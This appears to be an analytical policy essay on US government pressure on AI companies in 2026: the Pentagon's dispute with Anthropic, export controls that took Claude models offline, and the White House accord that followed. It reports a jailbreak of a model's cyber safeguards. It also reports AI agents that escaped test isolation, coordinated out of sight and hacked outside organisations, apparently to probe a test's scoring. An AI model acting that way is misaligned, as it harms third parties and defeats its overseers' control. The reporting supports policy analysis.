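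Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines reassurance with resilience and asks both countries to show restraint. This seems a better basis for policy than MAIM because mistakes would do less harm. If reassurance fails, a country still has its defences, whereas a mistaken act of sabotage could start a war.

### Beijing's view and the question of adoption

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts see the strategic importance of superintelligence as clearly as American ones do. Beijing's official warnings about losing control of AI support that assumption. But its economic plans give little sign that it expects superintelligence soon, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to threaten a war.

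When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. If Beijing saw a new American breakthrough the same way, Washington could not expect to calm it by pointing out that a dangerous project belonged to a private company. China might hold the US government responsible for a decision that Washington had not made and perhaps did not know about.

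To adopt MAIM, either government would have to tell its rival, at least in private, what kind of AI project it would disable, because a threat that the rival has not heard cannot deter it. Spying on laboratories or preparing cyberattacks would not be enough, since intelligence services do both in ordinary times. Chip controls, travel permits and the blocked sale of Manus slow a rival down or keep technology at home, but none of them conveys that warning. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has lobbied policymakers to put the strategy into action, but this is not evidence that any government has agreed.

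Parts of American policy conflict with MAIM, under which Washington would leave its most powerful AI projects vulnerable to Chinese sabotage. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. That is sensible protection against theft and sabotage, but it is at odds with the vulnerability MAIM requires.

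## Washington's use of coercive powers over Anthropic in 2026

A government can coerce an AI company on its own territory by simpler means than sabotage, and in 2026 Washington did so twice with Anthropic. In February and March the Pentagon excluded the company from military work because it would not lift two limits on the use of its model, Claude. In June the Commerce Department had the opposite objection and made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak.

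### The contract and the two refusals

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over a $200 million contract, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to S&P Global.

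The Pentagon said a private company must not decide how the armed forces use a tool in an emergency. It also said it had no plans for either use Anthropic refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. A promise to stay within the law didn't reassure him because, he said, the law lets the government buy scattered data about citizens, which an AI could assemble into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

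The dispute was mostly about who decides how the military can use Claude. The Pentagon has a point that a missile maker doesn't get to choose the targets, but Anthropic stays more involved after the sale than a missile maker does, because it trains, updates and maintains Claude for as long as the customer uses it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military contracts, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

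### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. It gives the president three powers that could matter for AI:

- He can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before all others.
- He can decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities when national defence requires it.
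- He can demand information. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

A person who wilfully refuses can face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company that breaks other contracts to comply doesn't have to pay damages. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

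No court has decided how the Act applies to an AI model. The table gives a rough estimate of how well the Act would support five orders.

| Order to Anthropic | Legal support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supplying Claude as sold, ahead of other customers | Strong | Few, since this is what the Act is for |
| Supply Claude without the two contractual limits | Disputed | Whether this is the same product |
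| Retrain Claude so that it stops refusing some requests | Weak | New work that Anthropic doesn't sell |
| Hand over the model's parameters | Weak | Anthropic sells answers, not the file |
| Train a new model for the armed forces | Weak | New work, which needs willing researchers |

The middle cases depend largely on Commerce Department rules that let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's usual terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of its usual terms and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The government would answer that the model is the same with or without the limits, and that no company can escape an emergency law by writing its own terms. That answer is fair for contractual limits but weaker for refusals trained into the model, because removing them takes new engineering.

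In 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. General Motors had already announced that it would make them, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused. An order to hand over Claude's parameters might count as taking property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Anthropic could also claim that forcing it to retrain Claude violates its freedom of speech, since American courts have sometimes treated software code as speech.

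Even if the Pentagon won in court, it might not get what it wants, because the researchers who would have to retrain the model could resign. The Act is much better suited to getting the government priority access to computing power, which a company can provide even if it is reluctant. Hegseth carried out his other threat instead.

### The supply-chain designation and the two lawsuits

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California lists these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the evidence for them slim. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six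 months while it barred defence contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic cited this contradiction in court.

The lost contract was worth $200 million, about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. The company could lose much more business from other customers, and it presented evidence that they might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

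The Pentagon relied on two laws that courts review separately, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252, for military purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
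| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government appealed the March order | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. She wrote that officials had no clear basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her March order did not force the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could lawfully switch to another supplier, according to the passage quoted by the radio station WFMD.

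*Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon denied any retaliation and told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion in labeling Anthropic a security risk. Most of the judges asked only whether his decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they were persuaded by Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and by Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to work during an operation.

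The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But it held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

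Henderson has the better argument. A supplier that might refuse to work in the middle of a battle is a real problem for an army, but the Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits in advance and could have bought from someone else. The law is mainly meant for hidden dangers, such as a chip that secretly sends data abroad. If an openly stated limit is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could blacklist almost any software company that restricts how customers use its products. In July a defence bill before Congress included language that would forbid designating American companies in this way for declining contract terms.

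The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they apply different laws. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

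### How one letter took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme. Only Fable's additional safeguards prevent its users from accessing Mythos's abilities.

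At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees but exempted lawful permanent residents. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models stayed available.

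Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to have a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

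The letter did not mention cybersecurity, but both sides later gave it as the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

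Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it, and the government has not published its own evidence. If the result is right, attackers could still get almost all of the same help elsewhere after Fable was withdrawn, including from a Chinese company outside Lutnick's authority. Officials may have had a better reason than the Amazon example, which is that someone who can get around a safeguard for a harmless task might later do so for a dangerous one. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos. This risk was a good reason to test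 the safeguards urgently, but it did little to justify withdrawing the model before the tests.

### Is a conversation with a model an export?

Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a Chinese colleague in California a secret chip design has therefore exported it to China. It is much less clear whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives the technology behind it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues.

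Users see only the model's answers, never its parameters or source code. The Commerce Department's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside export law, and they do not count a technology as released just because someone could access it. The department could argue that distillation lets foreigners copy a model through its answers. But the same rules exempt ordinary software in its finished form from the restriction on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though skilled programmers can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

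Commerce also cited a rule on foreign military intelligence that covers users from a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. Its other legal basis, a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better.

Rozenshtein finds it plausible that some of Fable's answers might be exports even if access to the model isn't, because export law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That could justify restricting dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify banning all foreigners from using the model, even for harmless tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

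In January the House passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the law already covered it. Commerce's November rule on renting chips abroad raises a similar doubt. Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

### Why the suspension ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. News reports put the length at two to three weeks, partly because they use different start and end points.

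Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to justify.

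Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass the safeguards, and computing power for government research. Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike a company whose main product the government can switch off.

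Both sides had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight, and some will want a domestic or Chinese alternative.

### From informal requests to seizure

These events fit fairly well with Kalash's argument that soft nationalization (control without ownership) usually comes before any seizure, and with Herd's illustration of polite requests backed by law. The table lists the main American powers roughly from mild to severe.

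| Power | What it gives the government | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring | Knowledge of new models | CAISI tests models before release |
| Contracts | A say in its own use of a product | Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic |
| Blacklisting | A way to cost a company customers | Supply-chain designation |
| Licences | A veto over who may use a model | June suspension |
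| Compulsory orders | First claim on a company's output | Threatened under the Defense Production Act |
| Shareholding | Influence as an owner | Intel, but none of the leading AI companies |
| Seizure | Full control of models and chips | None |

This ranking is approximate. A small shareholding can matter less than a licence, and the June letter did more immediate damage to Anthropic than many orders under the Defense Production Act would have. Washington also didn't use these powers in order. It threatened a compulsory order before it tried a blacklist, and it used a licence requirement while federal agencies were still working with the company on testing.

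These measures gave the government no control over Anthropic's research. The company kept its chips, its parameters and its right to train new models. The June order could have slowed research if it had lasted, because it cut off foreign employees from the newest models. Rozenshtein warns that some of those employees may have been needed to fix the safeguards. The order lasted only 18 days, so its effect on progress towards AGI was probably very small. Washington gained more influence over releases, which matters much more if a company intends to sell its AGI than if it keeps the system for its own use.

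### Speed, courts and dependence

The Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its release. The same department reportedly delayed action against suspected chip smugglers for half a year. By July 2026 it had gone nine months without adding anyone to its main export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). The officials and the law were largely the same in these cases, so Washington's speed depended less on its legal powers than on whether the Commerce Secretary wanted to use them.

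Lutnick could move quickly because he needed nobody's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments therefore had no chance to catch a mistake, as they can when they review a licence application. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to single companies instead of open rules for everyone.

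A closed model is also unusually easy to withdraw. Fable runs only on servers that Anthropic and its partners control, so one letter to Anthropic was enough to have it withdrawn. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to control, such as chips with serial numbers. Fable is a counterexample, though the argument does hold for open-weight models.

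Courts were too slow to matter in June. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after it sued. Even a ruling that quick against the June letter would have arrived about when the controls ended. Judge Lin's main ruling took five months, and the one in Washington took more than six. A frontier model can be out of date by then, so a company that wins in court may recover a product few people still want. The D.C. Circuit also wrote in April that it would not lightly interfere with the Pentagon's AI purchases during an active military conflict. If officials say that AGI is close and a rival is about to get it, judges will probably defer to them even more.

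Washington's need for Anthropic's models restrained it more than the courts did. A government that depends on a company's newest model can threaten to withdraw it from everyone else but can't go without it for long. The Pentagon demanded six more months of Claude because it could not immediately remove the model from systems that used it in military operations. In June, the first customers to regain access to Mythos were American companies and agencies, many of which needed it to defend their networks.

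This dependence will weaken if several companies offer equally good models. Hours after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could therefore punish Anthropic and still have frontier AI. If only one company had AGI, the government would be far more tempted to coerce it, and a mistake would do far more harm.

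### Did the pressure make AI safer?

The Pentagon wanted weaker limits, and Anthropic refused. But the armed forces replaced Claude with other models, so the limits that now apply are the ones other suppliers negotiated. Future suppliers may also write vaguer terms to avoid losing military customers over an openly stated limit, which would make it harder for the public to know what the armed forces are allowed to do with AI.

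Commerce got the stronger safeguards it wanted, but they inconvenience ordinary users. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found basic biology questions blocked after the model returned. Because less capable models could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, the specific fix probably improved security only slightly. Early government testing may prove more useful, since it could reveal a serious danger before anyone can exploit it.

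That testing is less voluntary than it looks. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July how Washington could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners before releasing them more widely in July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, writes that the government asked for this, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview mandatory. After what had happened to Fable, OpenAI would probably have felt compelled to comply even with a request.

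Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models, provided that independent tests supported the decision and the law guarded against political favouritism. Anthropic objected to the way Commerce acted, and its objection is strong. Companies can prepare for a published standard but not for a secret letter with a ninety-minute deadline, so they mainly learned from the letter to stay on good terms with officials. The Chinese government creates much the same incentive through permits and informal advice.

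Other companies supported Anthropic selectively. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case, but only in a personal capacity. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also filed one, which let their member companies object without signing it themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. Under the draft, severity depends on how much an attacker gains compared with existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much skill it takes and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

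## The White House accord and the refusal to slow down, autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline because people might misuse them. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being asked to. After that attack and several like it, some AI companies asked the US government to help them slow down, and it responded with a voluntary accord and a task force.

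### Agents that broke into outside systems

OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 of its agents could hack, and meant to keep them isolated. According to an August report by METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

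On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had put malicious code in a public software library, and the code ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

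None of these attacks was a disaster, and such accidents are most likely to happen during hacking tests. But the companies had failed to contain their own models, and OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done.

Both companies then slowed parts of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, according to Basu's (2026)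 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development across the industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

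The companies could not easily carry out the rest of the plan on their own. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output, so a joint slowdown without official approval could lead to legal action against them. They also cannot bind Chinese laboratories. Altman wrote that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay appeared, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That month he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He already held this view before the summer's attacks. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he cancelled the signing of an executive order on reviewing new models,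 telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed the voluntary version.

Trump also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "potentially bad" things. The June suspension shows that officials can withdraw a model quickly, but they can only use that power if they know about a danger. Hugging Face had to discover the July attack for itself, and the agents involved were in a test, not a product available to customers.

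### What the companies signed

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a definition within 60 days.

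The accord is one page long. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop it from getting into other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- a committee of independent board members who receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems

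These controls suit the problem fairly well. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an independent board committee might have made the executives act on those warnings.

But each company chooses its own auditor, and there is no common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes false accounts. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still act against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not, as it has against companies that broke published privacy promises. That would be weak enforcement, because the commitments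 are vague enough for a company to meet most of them on paper.

The accord adopts only one of Amodei's proposals, outside evaluation, and visiting auditors see less than evaluators working inside the company. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might one day become law, but they did not agree to limit the pace of development or to stop training if an auditor finds a serious fault. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

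### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

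The Force had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due on 12 February 2027 if the period began that day. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biological threats, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a duty would be the most useful result, since officials cannot respond to incidents that companies do not disclose.

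Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term, expects AI oversight to develop through discussion, as risk rules did in finance. He also sees speed as protection. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. His comparison with finance supports stronger rules than he has proposed, because the SEC and the Federal Reserve can inspect and punish banks and brokers.

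Kupor has gone further than the accord. He said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves, and that officials should be able to verify audits and enforce the results. But he opposed a general slowdown because America's adversaries would continue (*White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, from MeriTalk).

The Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October to support Clayton's. It will mainly prosecute foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, but one of its leaders said it would also press companies to keep control of how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecution is a poor remedy for an attack like the one in July, because American hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and no person seems to have intended that attack.

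### Congress and Trump's remarks in November

Voters were less satisfied with self-policing than Trump was. In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those measures may slow AI development more than anything in the accord, because companies need data centres to train larger models.

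The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That process is the one most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

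Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes most bills need, and at least 259 in the House. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, so 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

Trump may not veto it. After the election he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats, but he opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

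The two remarks are hard to reconcile. If domestic rules put a country behind its rival, its leader should prefer rules that bind the rival too. By rejecting international limits, Trump makes domestic ones look like a greater disadvantage.

### Does China make slowing down too dangerous?

Officials gave the same reason for refusing to slow down in May, September, October and November. They argued that China would not slow down, that the American lead was small enough to lose, and that losing it would be worse than the added risk of going fast. Their conclusion follows if all three claims are true.

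Beijing rejected a slowdown in autumn 2026, so China probably would not stop just because American companies did. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it behind, but Beijing's answer might change if Washington offered something in return, such as access to chips. Washington has not done so. Trump's statement that China "has no guardrails" is wrong. Chinese companies must test and register public chatbots, although these rules do not limit how capable a model may become.

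China also probably would not keep up its present speed if American development stopped. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and because they learn from American models, they would have less to copy. Many also have other priorities. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, says in Transformer that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and using AI in physical machines. Two of the country's best-known AI scientists, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think real AGI will need a body, and Zhu doubts that larger language models will lead to it.

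As for the size of the lead, Trump has claimed a year or more, while the best measurements put it at about seven months. A simple calculation shows how much a slowdown would cost. If American companies work at a fraction f of their normal speed for T months while China keeps its own pace, a lead of L months shrinks to

L − (1 − f)T

| American slowdown | Lead left from 7 months | Lead left from 12 months |
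|---|---|---|
| Full stop for two weeks | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Half speed for six months | 4 | 9 |
| Full stop for six months | 1 | 6 |
| Full stop for a year | China leads by 5 | 0 |

Trump's figure weakens his own argument, because if it is right, American companies could stop for six months and still have almost as large a lead as the measurements give them today. If the measurements are right, a long halt would be a serious gamble, but a pause like OpenAI's in August would shrink the lead only slightly, even if every American company joined it. The formula also assumes that China's progress would not slow when it had less to copy. If it slowed by a quarter, a six-month stop would leave 2.5 months of a seven-month lead instead of one.

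The administration has not treated the lead as fragile in its other decisions. It approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced chips to buyers with Chinese ties, which could have reduced the lead far more than an audit requirement would. Many safety rules would delay development little or not at all. Reporting a break-in to the government doesn't stop a training run, and better security would help the United States keep its lead by making models harder to steal.

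The claim that losing the lead would be worse than the added risk is the hardest to test. Suppose that a pause lowers the chance of an AI disaster by r and raises the chance that China gets AGI first by q. If D is the harm of a disaster and C the harm of a Chinese victory, the pause is worthwhile when

r × D > q × C

If r is 2% and q is 10%, both invented figures, a pause is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese victory. People who think an AI disaster could kill everyone will probably agree that it would be, but those who have in mind hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the lower end of Amodei's warning, may not. If the danger is a hoax, r is zero and no pause is worthwhile.

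A brief loss of the lead would matter most if AGI were close and gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but then the danger of losing control of it would be close too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events have proved wrong. If he is right, the United States could fall behind for a few months and recover.

A better argument for speed is that a pause may not prevent a disaster if China builds the same dangerous system some months later. In that case r is small, and the United States has given up its lead for little benefit. This is a good reason to use any pause to develop safety methods that other countries would also adopt. The argument is weaker for the dangers of 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American and the most capable models are the most likely to do serious damage.

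So the argument about China justifies caution about a long halt by the United States alone, but not refusing mandatory audits and incident reports, or refusing to ask Beijing what it would accept in exchange for limits on both sides.

### Who built the race story, and do they believe it?

AI companies did much to spread the argument that Trump now uses against some of them. In Transformer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, which traces the argument to the American reaction to China's 2017 AI plan. That year, according to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

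Others cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument against a California bill to require safety tests. OpenAI's submission on the White House's 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

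The story also helped to sell military contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese progress and won large orders. The contractors benefited from the story, but that does not show their warnings were false, and China has made real progress since then.

Many of the people who tell the story also seem to believe it, as Transformer concedes. The Biden administration's policy is good evidence of this. Officials restricted chip sales partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, even though the restrictions cost American chipmakers money. Transformer's main funder had financed some of the research centres that influenced those officials, so the criticism is more credible because it goes against the funder's own record.

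People can also believe in policies that serve their own interests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to outbuild China, soon afterwards started an investment fund that bought into energy, chips and data centres and reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion. Amodei has warned for years about a Chinese lead and wants stricter chip controls, which would not hurt Anthropic. But he now asks for limits on his own company's pace, which someone who cared only about avoiding regulation would be unlikely to do.

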